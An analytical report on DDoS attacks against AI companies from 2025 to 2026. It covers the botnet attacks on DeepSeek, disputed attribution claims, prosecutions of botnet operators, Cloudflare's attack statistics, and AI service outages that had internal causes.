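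XLab's expert concluded from the arrival of the botnets that the attackers had "procured professional botnet attack services". RapperBot attacked more than 100 targets a day on average, in countries including Brazil, Belarus, Russia, China and Sweden. HailBot also attacked more than 100, in places including mainland China, Hong Kong, the United States, Britain and Germany. A group with a cause is unlikely to have so many unrelated targets, which suggests that the botnets were run as businesses with many customers.

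This is a reasonable conclusion, and US prosecutors later described RapperBot in the same way. For HailBot, the only evidence is XLab's claim and the pattern of targets. Even for RapperBot, the pattern shows how the botnet usually operated, not what happened on 30 January. Its operator has since agreed to a statement that he attacked targets for his own benefit as well as for paying customers. If a customer ordered the attack on DeepSeek, it could have been anyone with the money, including someone who had no part in the earlier attacks.

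### Inferences about nationality and motive

NSFOCUS traced the largest shares of what it called attack infrastructure to the United States (20%), the United Kingdom (17%) and Australia (9%). It then referred to "overseas attackers", but these percentages do not show that the attackers were outside China. NSFOCUS did not explain how it had counted. If it counted the machines that sent the reflected traffic, it located only the misused servers, which an attacker in any country, including China, could have used. The three countries also account for less than half of the total.

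XLab's list of addresses has the same weakness. XLab traced the HTTP floods to hundreds or thousands of proxy addresses, mostly in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. All the password guessing came from US addresses, but half of those were the exits of VPNs, services that hide where a user is. XLab suspected a connection with the restrictions on overseas users. Perhaps people who could no longer register were trying to get into existing accounts, though Global Times reported no evidence for that.

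NSFOCUS also argued that a professional team must have planned the attacks, because new ones followed soon after DeepSeek changed its address. But following an address change takes less skill than this implies. A company has to publish its new address in the DNS so that customers can find it, and an attacker who targets a name, such as api.deepseek.com, can find the new address with an ordinary lookup. The new attacks also did not begin until 13 hours after DeepSeek's midnight notice. One of them started within 12 seconds of the same time of day as the attack of 26 January, so somebody may have scheduled them, although the timing could be a coincidence.

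Antiy's analysts concluded that HailBot's developers had put the phrase "hail china mainland" in the malware to frame China and hide where the malware came from, partly because the wording did not sound like something a Chinese speaker would write. Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, went further in an interview with Huanqiu, Global Times' Chinese-language site. He called HailBot's operators a group with hostile political views towards China and said that RapperBot's operators had an American cultural background. The article also warned that a state might be behind attacks on successful Chinese products.

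A few days later, his own company published evidence that weakens the argument about HailBot. Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* (2025) describes two other large groups of HailBot samples that display different messages. One is a vulgar joke, and the other reads "I just wanna look after my cats, man." Different people may have written the three messages, but these two make political conviction seem a less likely explanation for the phrase about China. The phrase also had nothing to do with DeepSeek in particular, since somebody had uploaded the sample that Antiy analysed to a public malware-scanning service in September 2024, four months before R1 came out.

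Xiao was closer to the truth about RapperBot, since the man prosecutors later identified as its operator lived in Oregon. But an interest in rap is poor evidence of nationality, and Antiy had warned that the widespread reuse of Mirai's code makes it hard to tell who controls a botnet. Knowing where the operator lived also doesn't reveal who his customers were. The malware samples can show how the botnets work and what code they share, but not who chose DeepSeek as a target or why. Nobody has published evidence that a government was involved or that a commercial rival paid for the attacks, another motive XLab raised in general terms.

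### The X outage of March 2025

On 10 March 2025, less than six weeks after the botnet attack on DeepSeek, Elon Musk's social network X went down repeatedly. Musk said that a "massive cyberattack" was under way and that the attackers had a lot of resources. He later told Fox Business that the IP addresses came from "the Ukraine area", but that X was not sure exactly what had happened.

XLab concluded that the RapperBot botnet was one of the causes of the X outage, according to Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025). Users' reports of problems clustered between 22:00 and 02:00 Beijing time, and XLab saw RapperBot's command servers send attack orders in the same period. This is better evidence than a Telegram claim that coincides with an outage, because XLab observed the orders themselves. It does not establish how much of the traffic that reached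 X came from RapperBot.

A pro-Palestinian group called Dark Storm Team claimed responsibility for the attack on X, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The claim is compatible with XLab's finding, since the group could have rented the botnet, but it could also have taken credit for somebody else's attack. Musk's remark about Ukraine has the same flaw as the NSFOCUS percentages, because attackers elsewhere could have used hijacked devices in Ukraine.

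XLab again suggested powerful backers, saying that RapperBot's scale might require support from large organisations or even a state. But the botnet attacked a Chinese AI company in January and an American social network in March, which does not fit well with a campaign by either country against the other. The choice of targets is easier to explain if the botnet was rented out, because the two attacks would not need a shared motive.

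### The US case against RapperBot

On 19 August 2025, US prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusions. *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, the announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska, describes a network of roughly 65,000 to 95,000 hijacked devices. The network's attacks commonly measured two to three terabits per second, and the largest may have exceeded six. Attacks of these sizes are well above Cloudflare's threshold for "hyper-volumetric".

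The investigation began with a control server in Arizona. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the hosting company's records led to a PayPal account, which led to Foltz's Gmail address. Google's records showed that he had constantly searched for news about RapperBot. Federal agents searched his home on 6 August and took control of the botnet. Foltz admitted building and running it, and said he shared the profits equally with a partner he knew only as "Slaykings". In *USA v Butler Redacted Affidavit of Criminal Complaint* (2026), from a separate case, the agent who swore the affidavit stated that they had led the investigations of both RapperBot and Anonymous Sudan.

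The complaint contains much more about money than about politics. The most frequent and lucrative customers extorted online businesses, including many gambling operations based in China. Their threats were credible because defence is expensive. The investigator who wrote the complaint tested the botnet while interviewing Foltz and estimated that a single 30-second attack could cost a victim between $500 and $10,000. Foltz and his partner limited most customers to 60-second attacks to attract less attention, but let a few who paid well launch longer and larger ones.

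The two men also avoided targets that would bring more trouble than income. When the operators of Aisuru, a rival botnet, attacked Brian Krebs's security website, Slaykings told Foltz that "you just get a lot of problems for zero money". That attitude makes it less likely that they attacked DeepSeek for political reasons of their own, but a customer could still have had such reasons.

Surviving records show more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 separate victims between April and early August 2025. Most of the victims were in China, Japan, the United States, Ireland and Hong Kong, in descending order. If the count begins on 1 April, that is about 2,900 attacks and 140 new victims a day. The victim figure agrees well with XLab's earlier estimate of more than 100 targets a day, which gives some reason to trust XLab's monitoring of the botnet.

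Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor KrebsOnSecurity's account of the complaint mentions DeepSeek. Prosecutors mention a US government network, many American technology companies and "a popular social media platform", which press reports identify as X. Tencent Technical Engineering's *Inside the RapperBot DDoS Botnet* cites the US Department of Justice when it lists DeepSeek, X and Tencent's games among the victims, but the department's announcement names none of the three. The omission doesn't show that RapperBot did not attack DeepSeek, because Foltz admitted to deleting the records of users and attacks about once a week, and the surviving data begin more than two months after the attack that XLab observed.

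Foltz signed a plea agreement on 21 August 2026, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield, a local news outlet. He agreed to plead guilty to the single charge, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison, and the court may also order him to compensate victims. When the outlet reported the agreement, he had not yet entered the plea before a judge, and the court had not set a sentencing date. The agreement covers his operation of RapperBot from January 2021 to August 2025, which includes the attack on DeepSeek. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any customer for ordering that attack, or anyone for the reflection attacks and HTTP floods that disrupted DeepSeek before the botnets joined in.

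## 2025 and 2026: what traffic measurements show about attacks on AI companies

In its regular reports on DDoS attacks, Cloudflare described a sharp rise in HTTP attack traffic against some generative AI companies in September 2025. It also listed generative AI companies among the customers hit by very large attacks in the last three months of that year. Cloudflare published few details, so it is fairly clear that attackers were sending traffic to AI services in late 2025, but not how much they sent or whether it disrupted anything. The text of Cloudflare's two reports on 2026 does not mention AI companies.

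### Cloudflare's reports, edition by edition

Cloudflare says its network protects about 20% of the web. Its reports count attacks that it detected and blocked, so a high number does not mean that anyone lost service. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026) describes an extreme example: 13.5 million attacks over 18 days in early 2025 on Cloudflare's own network and on infrastructure it protects. Cloudflare discovered the campaign only when preparing its report on the quarter in which it took place.

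| Period covered | Most attacked industry | Statement about AI companies in the text |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Information technology and services | HTTP attack traffic on a sample of generative AI services rose by up to 347% in a month |
| October to December 2025 | Telecommunications | Hyper-volumetric attacks "heavily targeted" generative AI customers |
| January to June 2026 | Media, production and publishing | None |
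| July to September 2026 | Media, production and publishing | None |

Cloudflare does not list AI as a separate industry in the rankings it describes. It probably counts AI developers under information technology, computer software or the internet, which also include thousands of other companies.

Cloudflare's industry rankings for 2026 still give a rough upper limit on AI developers' share of attacks. In the first half of the year, media companies received 14.2% of the hostile HTTP requests that Cloudflare blocked, nearly four times as much as the next industry. No other industry, including any that contains AI developers, can have received much more than 4%. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) puts the media share for that quarter at 21%. Cloudflare reported that the share fell to roughly a quarter of that level in the third quarter,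 or about 5%. Media companies still ranked first, so no other industry can have received more than about 5%. If AI developers are spread over several categories, their combined share could be higher than either limit, though other companies in those categories would account for part of the total.

Which sector ranks as the most targeted depends heavily on the choice of categories. Cloudflare's review of 2025 named "People and Society" the most targeted sector of the year, but that label does not top either ranking for the second half.

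### The 347% rise in September 2025

Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) wrote in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that HTTP attack traffic against generative AI companies, measured in a sample of leading services, had monthly spikes "as high as 347%" in September. The heading above that passage, "DDoS attacks against AI surge by 347%", makes a much broader claim because it omits the sample, presents the peak as the general rise, and describes an increase in traffic as an increase in attacks.

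A rise of 347% multiplies the traffic by 4.47:

September traffic = August traffic × (1 + 3.47)

Cloudflare did not publish the August figure, so the 347% rise could reflect one short attack or a sustained campaign. If a service received 17 million hostile requests in August, that rise would add 59 million in September. A flood of 1 million requests per second delivers that many in about a minute, so one such attack could account for the entire rise. Floods of this size were not rare, since 4% of the HTTP attacks that Cloudflare blocked that quarter exceeded that rate. If the August figure was 17 billion, the same percentage would mean a sustained campaign.

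The reported "spikes" are also hard to interpret because Cloudflare did not disclose how many services it sampled, what the typical change was, or whether traffic fell again in October. Attack traffic varies a lot from month to month, so if Cloudflare looked at ten services and reported the largest increase among them, it would probably have found a large one in most months.

Across all of Cloudflare's customers, the number of HTTP attacks fell by 41% in the third quarter, to 2.4 million. The rise at AI companies therefore does not look like part of a general surge, which is a reason to take it a bit more seriously. However, a quarterly count of attacks is not directly comparable with a monthly volume of traffic.

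Yoachimik and Pacheco connected the rise with public concern about AI. In the same month, a Tony Blair Institute poll found that Britons saw AI more as an economic risk than as an opportunity, and the UK Law Commission began a review of the government's use of AI. Only the timing connects these events to the attacks. Both events were British, but Cloudflare did not say that the attacks came from Britain, targeted British services or followed either event by a few days. AI is in the news every month, so a spike at any other time would also have coincided with some AI news. The same report pairs a rise in attacks on carmakers with a trade dispute between the EU and China, again without evidence about who carried out the attacks.

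When Cloudflare surveyed customers about attacks in the second quarter of 2025, 71% did not know who had attacked them. Among the other 29%, 63% blamed competitors, 21% blamed states or groups working for them, and 5% blamed unhappy customers or users. These answers are unproven suspicions and cover all industries, but they suggest that commercial rivalry is at least as worth considering as public anger when nobody has claimed an attack.

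Cloudflare sells DDoS protection, so it has a reason to publish its most alarming number, though not necessarily to invent one. It can observe attack traffic directly, and it probably did see at least one leading AI service receive several times more than in August. The figure does not support a claim about the whole industry.

### "Heavily targeted" by very large attacks

Cloudflare said that most hyper-volumetric attacks in the last quarter of 2025 were aimed at telecommunications companies, and that gaming companies and providers of generative AI were "also heavily targeted". It did not say what share of the attacks were aimed at AI providers.

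PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026), which drew on a copy of the report from Cloudflare, gives the shares of hyper-volumetric attacks by industry. Telecommunications companies received 42%, information technology companies 15%, and gaming companies 2%. Cloudflare still called gaming heavily targeted, so the share for generative AI could have been just as small. It could also have been much larger, because the three published shares leave 41% of the attacks unaccounted for.

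The 2% was probably a few dozen attacks, any one of which would be serious for an unprotected company. Cloudflare counted 1,304 hyper-volumetric attacks in the third quarter and reported a 40% increase in the fourth, which gives about 1,830. Two per cent of that is about 37.

Press coverage made the statement sound more precise than it was. In *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, Paganini (2026) wrote that the largest attacks mainly hit telecommunications companies, "followed by" gaming and generative AI. That wording implies a ranking, which cannot be right if information technology received 15% and gaming 2%.

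### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Most of the record attacks in this period came from two related botnets. Aisuru, a rival of the RapperBot botnet that attacked DeepSeek, appeared in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In October 2025 somebody used Aisuru to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, with a modified version of the same malware.

Kimwolf grew quickly because it could infect devices that earlier botnets could not reach. A home router normally blocks connections from strangers on the internet to the devices behind it. *Kimwolf botnet leverages residential proxies to hijack 2M+ Android devices* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Kimwolf got past this barrier mainly through residential proxy networks, which send their customers' traffic through ordinary household connections. Most of the devices it infected were Android TV boxes. The security company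 Synthient disclosed the weakness behind this method on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices.

Estimates of the botnets' size vary widely:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Infected devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's quarterly report, early December 2025 | Aisuru | 1 to 4 million |
| Cloudflare's threat brief, a week later | Aisuru | About 500,000 |
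| XLab | Kimwolf | More than 1.8 million |
| Synthient | Kimwolf | More than 2 million |
| US prosecutors, March 2026 | Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others | More than 3 million |

The threat brief is Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025). Cloudflare (2026) gave a similar figure of 400,000 to 500,000 in slides published by the US National Association of Secretaries of State. Its higher estimate of 1 to 4 million may include Kimwolf, since it gave the same range for both botnets together in February 2026. XLab estimated Kimwolf's size by taking over one of its command domains and counting the machines that tried to contact it. It saw about 2.7 million IP addresses in three days and then lowered the estimate, presumably because one device can appear under several addresses.

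People other than the operators also used both botnets. Distributors rented out Aisuru in "chunks" for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco. A customer who rented a tenth of a botnet capable of 29.7 Tbps would have about 3 Tbps, as much as a typical RapperBot attack. Kimwolf's main business was relaying other people's traffic through the infected devices, and attacks were a second use, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Kimwolf’ Android Botnet Ensnares 1.8 Million Devices*.

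The 29.7 Tbps attack was a flood of UDP packets. Aisuru spread them over an average of 15,000 of the target's ports every second, so filtering any single port would have stopped almost none of the traffic. The attack's date is uncertain because the quarterly report places it in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, while the threat brief dates it to 6 October in one passage and 31 October in another. The record 31.4 Tbps attack followed in November and lasted 35 seconds.

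On 19 December the botnets began a longer campaign, which Cloudflare called "The Night Before Christmas". It consisted of 902 hyper-volumetric attacks on Cloudflare and its customers. The largest by volume reached 24 Tbps, below the November record, but the HTTP floods peaked at 205 million requests per second. That is about 10,000 times the rate in the earlier example, where 10,000 hijacked machines sent 20,000 requests per second. A chatbot could not answer requests at that rate, so it would stay online only if a company such as Cloudflare recognised and discarded them first. Cloudflare says it stopped all 902 attacks, but it did not say how many were aimed at AI companies.

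Aisuru's known targets in the autumn of 2025 were mostly in other industries. Cloudflare's threat brief, which covers late September to early November, puts telecommunications companies' share of the attacks at more than 60% in one passage and 73% in another. Information technology companies received 12.7%, gaming companies 7.8% and cybersecurity companies 6.4%. That leaves at most 13% for all other industries, or almost nothing if the higher telecommunications figure is correct. AI developers can therefore have received only a small share of these attacks, unless Cloudflare counted them as information technology companies. The attacks on generative AI companies in the quarterly report may have come later, or from other botnets.

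Record attacks are also poor evidence of whom the attackers wanted to harm. Cloudflare thought many of Aisuru's attacks on telecommunications companies were tests. It suggested in its slides that the operators were proving they could exceed 20 Tbps before using that capacity on unprotected targets.

### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, US investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other equipment that controlled the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators at the same time. Akamai, one of more than twenty organisations that helped, said the operation also shut down the DDoS-for-hire services connected with the botnets.

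The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the Aisuru botnet issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000. Some attackers demanded money from victims, and some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. The announcement also mentions attacks on the U.S. Defense Department's network. Aisuru had a reputation for avoiding government and military targets, so either the reputation was wrong or one of the other botnets was responsible.

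The figure for Kimwolf is hard to reconcile with XLab's count of 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025. The two were almost certainly counting different things. If XLab counted each order once for every device that received it, 1.7 billion commands to 1.8 million devices would be about 940 separate orders, well within the prosecutors' total. This is a guess about XLab's method. A command count is hard to interpret unless the observer explains what counts as one command.

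KrebsOnSecurity's sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as one of the two main suspects. Canadian police arrested the other, Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The next day, a US court unsealed a complaint charging him with operating Kimwolf. He also faces charges in Canada, and all the charges remain allegations.

In April, in a separate action against DDoS-for-hire services called Operation PowerOFF, authorities in 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and targeted more than 75,000 users of the services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown on DDoS-for-hire* describes the American part as an effort to charge administrators and seize the websites where customers order attacks.

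### Fewer giant attacks, more small ones

Cloudflare blocked 130 network-layer attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. It suggested that the 69% fall in the third quarter might reflect the March takedown of the four botnets. But the takedown came twelve days before the end of the first quarter, so the sixfold increase in the second quarter also came after it.

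The takedown may still have contributed to the later fall. Rival operators could have taken over the vulnerable devices in the spring and then lost them, or Butler's arrest and Operation PowerOFF may have mattered more than the seizure of the servers. Cloudflare's quarterly totals are too coarse to distinguish between these explanations. New botnets, such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, had appeared by the autumn, and an attack by a Mirai-family botnet in August lasted almost 50 hours.

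In its summary, Cloudflare reported a 69% fall in giant attacks and a 208% rise in short, low-bandwidth attacks in the third quarter of 2026. But the figures behind the 208% cover all network-layer attacks, which increased from 5.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 18.2 million a year later. The 69% fall is a change from one quarter to the next. To give both changes the same baseline, the table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the average quarter in the first half of the year.

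| | Average quarter, January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks above 1 Tbps | 468 | 251 | −46% |
| All network-layer attacks | 11.6 million | 18.2 million | +57% |
| Hostile HTTP requests | 14.8 trillion | 14.4 trillion | −3% |

Both trends remain, though each is smaller than Cloudflare reported. Almost all of the additional attacks were small. In the third quarter, 98% stayed below 1 Gbps. Cloudflare regards large numbers of short attacks as typical of booter services.

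The third row is probably the most important for AI developers, because HTTP floods put load on the software that answers users. That traffic hardly changed. Taken alone, either the collapse of giant attacks or the 208% surge would mislead a developer about the threat to its chatbot. These totals cover all of Cloudflare's customers, so they can't be used to tell whether AI companies received more or less of the traffic than before.

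The count of 1,304 hyper-volumetric attacks in the third quarter of 2025 is not comparable with the 130 in early 2026, because the older count appears to include attacks that passed 1 billion packets per second without reaching 1 Tbps. Comparing the two gives a fall of 90% that may not have happened. For attacks above 1 Tbps alone, SiliconANGLE reports 219 in the fourth quarter of 2025, which means a fall of 41% by early 2026.

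The earlier editions also conflict with one another. Cloudflare reported more than 6,500 hyper-volumetric attacks in the second quarter of 2025, but later described the third quarter's 1,304 as a 54% increase, which implies about 850 in the second quarter. For the second quarter, it also reported around 20 million HTTP attacks above 1 million requests per second, but only 4.1 million HTTP attacks of any size. Cloudflare may have changed its definitions, and at least one of the numbers must be mislabeled. It is safer to compare figures within a single edition than across several.

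### Independent checks and confirmation by developers

PC Gamer, SiliconANGLE and Paganini all took their numbers on attacks by industry from Cloudflare, so their articles do not corroborate its figures. An independent check would have to come from a company that measures traffic itself, such as Akamai, Netscout or Radware. To be useful, it would have to include the number of AI customers and the amount of attack traffic they normally receive, which are missing from the 347% figure.

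The commands sent to botnets would be even better evidence, because each command specifies its target. XLab used such commands to link RapperBot to the attacks on DeepSeek and X. XLab and Cloudflare assisted the investigation of Aisuru and Kimwolf, and prosecutors evidently have records of the commands, since they counted them. A breakdown of those commands by target would show how many customers paid for attacks on AI companies. The Justice Department's announcement does not include this breakdown or name an AI developer among the victims.

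Cloudflare did not name the AI services it sampled in September 2025 or those that the very large attacks targeted later, and it cited no confirmation from any of them, so readers cannot use its reports to match an attack with a particular outage. The evidence was better for November 2023 and January 2025, when OpenAI and DeepSeek published their own notices. Elon Musk, who also owns the AI developer xAI, reported a cyberattack in March 2025, but it was on the social network X.

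A developer's silence is only weak evidence that nobody attacked it. If Cloudflare blocked the hostile traffic before it reached the chatbot, users would have noticed nothing and the developer would have had no outage to explain.

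## AI service outages that were not attacks

An outage is weak evidence of an attack because AI services often fail without one. OpenAI's public list of incidents has 36 entries for July 2026 and 19 for August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. If the July incidents had fallen at random, about two days in three would have had at least one. A hacktivist group that announced an attack on OpenAI for a particular day that month would probably have found an incident to take credit for, though perhaps a minor one.

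### The rise in user reports

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe studied US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. The reports included 3.72 million about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms AWS and Azure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). The four AI services had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

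A day counts as a major disruption if a service receives more than ten times its own median number of daily reports:

threshold = 10 × median daily reports over the whole study period

This definition makes a fast-growing service look worse. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and those months lower its median. By March 2026 it averaged 2,830 reports a day, three times as many as in February, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A service with a median of 200 reports has a threshold of 2,000. If it later has ten times as many users, who complain as often as before, it will reach that threshold on an ordinary day without any change in reliability. ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience in early 2025, had some of the largest spikes in the data but only two major disruption days.

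Claude's problems appear to have been real, even by Anthropic's own figures. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. By early September the figure had improved to 99.5%, or about 11 hours.

User reports show how many people complained about a problem, but not how many requests failed, for how long, or why. Repeated login failures may come from a fault in the app, the developer's system for distributing requests, its cloud provider or its content delivery network. In October 2025, a DNS fault at AWS led to more than 315,000 US reports, and a failure at Azure nine days later led to nearly 96,000. Many of the people who sent those reports would have seen much the same thing during a DDoS attack.

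Ookla attributes Claude's disruptions to rapid growth. That is plausible, since demand also overloaded DeepSeek in January 2025, but the reports alone can't confirm it, and some of the 51 days could include undisclosed attacks.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began to fail within about 80 minutes of one another. The table combines times and explanations from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI is the Musk company also known as xAI. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. All times are Pacific.

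| Service | Start | Recovery | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, incident closed at 9:55 | A routing error |

Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage. But SpaceXAI did not name those partners, and Anthropic did not say whether its problem was related to the Memphis outage. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5, had also failed for 19 minutes that morning before Grok had any reported trouble.

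OpenAI's outage is harder to connect with the others because OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can stop a service without any extra demand. Some users on X suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, and the order of events fits that explanation. OpenAI also recorded another period of errors after the first fix, and the routing error may not explain it.

A failure at a shared supplier is another possible explanation. Many reports blamed a failure in Azure's East US region, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Microsoft's official history. AWS and Google Cloud reported no outages either, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

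If the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause, the remaining coincidence is that OpenAI had an incident the same morning. At its August rate of 19 incidents a month, the chance of a new one in any three-hour period is about 7%. That makes the overlap less surprising, although IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes this incident as ChatGPT's largest in more than a year by number of reports.

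IBTimes Australia also says that nobody had identified a DDoS attack as a common cause. OpenAI named a specific technical fault, which makes an attack unlikely in its case. SpaceXAI said where its failure happened but not what failed, and "infrastructure issue" could describe many kinds of problem. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked these companies that morning, but the statements about Claude and Grok are too vague to rule out an attack.

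Even the number of affected services is uncertain. Google posted no incident for Gemini, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* treats Gemini's disruption as less firmly established than the others. But *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that outside monitoring recorded a brief rise in Gemini API failures.

### Cloudflare's false alarm in November 2025

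Engineers with full access to a network's logs can also mistake an internal error for an attack. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare made many of its customers' websites unreachable. It disrupted ChatGPT and Downdetector, which many people would have used to check what was wrong. Pingoru's *Ookla incident* (2025), a copy of Ookla's status notice, lists a disruption of more than 22 hours.

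Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers had changed the permissions on a database. A routine query then began to return duplicate entries, which went into a file used by Cloudflare's Bot Management system, which estimates whether a person or a program sent each request. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the system bases this estimate on, and the software could hold at most 200. When a file with more than 200 reached Cloudflare's machines, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

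Cloudflare says its engineers "initially wrongly suspected" a very large DDoS attack. They had some good reasons:

- The errors came and went. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced faulty ones, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Internal errors rarely behave like that.
- Cloudflare's status page went down too, although it ran entirely on other companies' infrastructure. This was a coincidence, but some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both.
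- The Aisuru botnet had recently carried out a series of very large attacks, and engineers worried in their internal chat that this was another.

Engineers first focused on a storage service that was responding badly. By 13:37, about two hours into the investigation, they were confident that the Bot Management file was the cause. They replaced it with an older version, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

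Technical details make Cloudflare's denial of an attack much more credible. Restoring the old file fixed the problem, which it would not have done if hostile traffic had been the cause. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software also received wrong bot scores instead of error pages, and a faulty file explains that difference much better than a flood of traffic does. The denial would not be very convincing without this evidence, because a successful DDoS attack would embarrass a company that sells protection against them.

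Outside monitoring by ThousandEyes (2025) also gave some support. It detected HTTP 500 errors, which indicate that servers are reachable but cannot process requests. These errors are evidence against a saturated network link, though an HTTP flood can also produce them.

Cloudflare's mistake is a reason to treat early statements by victims with caution. In November 2023, while its outages were still going on, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack". A company's account is more reliable when its engineers have had time to test other explanations.

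### How operators distinguish the causes

An operator can start diagnosing an outage by checking whether incoming traffic rose before the errors began. It does when too many customers arrive at once, whereas a faulty software change usually causes errors while traffic is still normal. An attack often looks like a rush of customers at first, so the operator also has to examine who is sending the requests and what they are requesting.

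| Check | Too much demand | Internal error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic before the first errors | Rises | Normal | Usually rises, but a few costly requests may be enough |
| Senders | Mostly genuine customers | The usual customers | Often proxies, hijacked devices or misused servers |
| Recent events | A launch, publicity or a rival's outage | A software change or maintenance | Sometimes a threat or a ransom demand |
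| What restores service | More capacity or limits on use | Undoing the change | Filtering out hostile traffic |

The last check is the closest to an experiment, because if engineers undo one change and the service recovers at once, that change was probably the cause.

Automatic retries can make an internal failure look like an attack. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive every second and a routing error sends them all to servers that can handle only 4,000. At least 6,000 fail. If customers' software automatically resends each failed request, traffic rises to at least 16,000 requests per second without any new users. An engineer who looks only at the later traffic could easily conclude that a flood of requests caused the errors.

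According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change on 14 July 2026 overloaded ChatGPT's web service by concentrating traffic on a small part of the available capacity, and some users could not load the site for about 40 minutes. OpenAI reported no unusual demand.

An internal program can also overload a system as an attack would. On 2 June 2026, a faulty configuration caused one of OpenAI's own services to keep opening connections to a shared system until it had used up much of that system's capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Some Codex users then received error 429, which normally means a customer has sent too many requests. These users were within their limits, but the system that checks the limits was failing.

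Repeated outages are also weak evidence of a determined attacker. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's services failed, recovered and failed again an hour and a half later. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers had removed an incompatible configuration, but a separate bug caused an automated system to restore it. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days.

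Defences against DDoS attacks can cause outages even when there is no attack. On 23 July, an infrastructure provider's maintenance cut off traffic to one of the regions OpenAI used. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automated DDoS protections started dropping traffic in other regions, and OpenAI's services took another three hours to recover fully. OpenAI (2026) did not explain what triggered the protections, but the sudden return of normal traffic may have looked like a flood. In another incident, misconfigured DDoS rules blocked files that browsers needed to display ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show a response.

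Some outages have more than one cause, as DeepSeek's probably did. In such cases, an operator has to measure genuine and hostile requests separately to tell whether the service would have stayed up without the hostile traffic.

### What companies could publish, and why they might not

Outsiders would learn most from a graph of incoming requests and errors alongside their normal levels. They would also need the times of software changes, the type and number of senders, and the action that restored service. Records from an independent company, such as XLab's record of botnet commands directed at DeepSeek, would be better still.

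OpenAI's write-ups usually give the times, the cause and the repair, but no traffic measurements. Cloudflare's account of its November outage also includes a graph of errors, a detailed timeline and the code that failed. The brief statements about Claude and Grok on 3 September contain almost none of this. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers cannot judge how likely such failures are to recur.

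A company that has been attacked may have good reasons to keep quiet. Confirming the attack gives hacktivists the attention they want, may encourage imitators, can reveal which part of a service is vulnerable, and may worry customers and investors. In June 2023, Anonymous Sudan accused Microsoft of concealing the group's attack.

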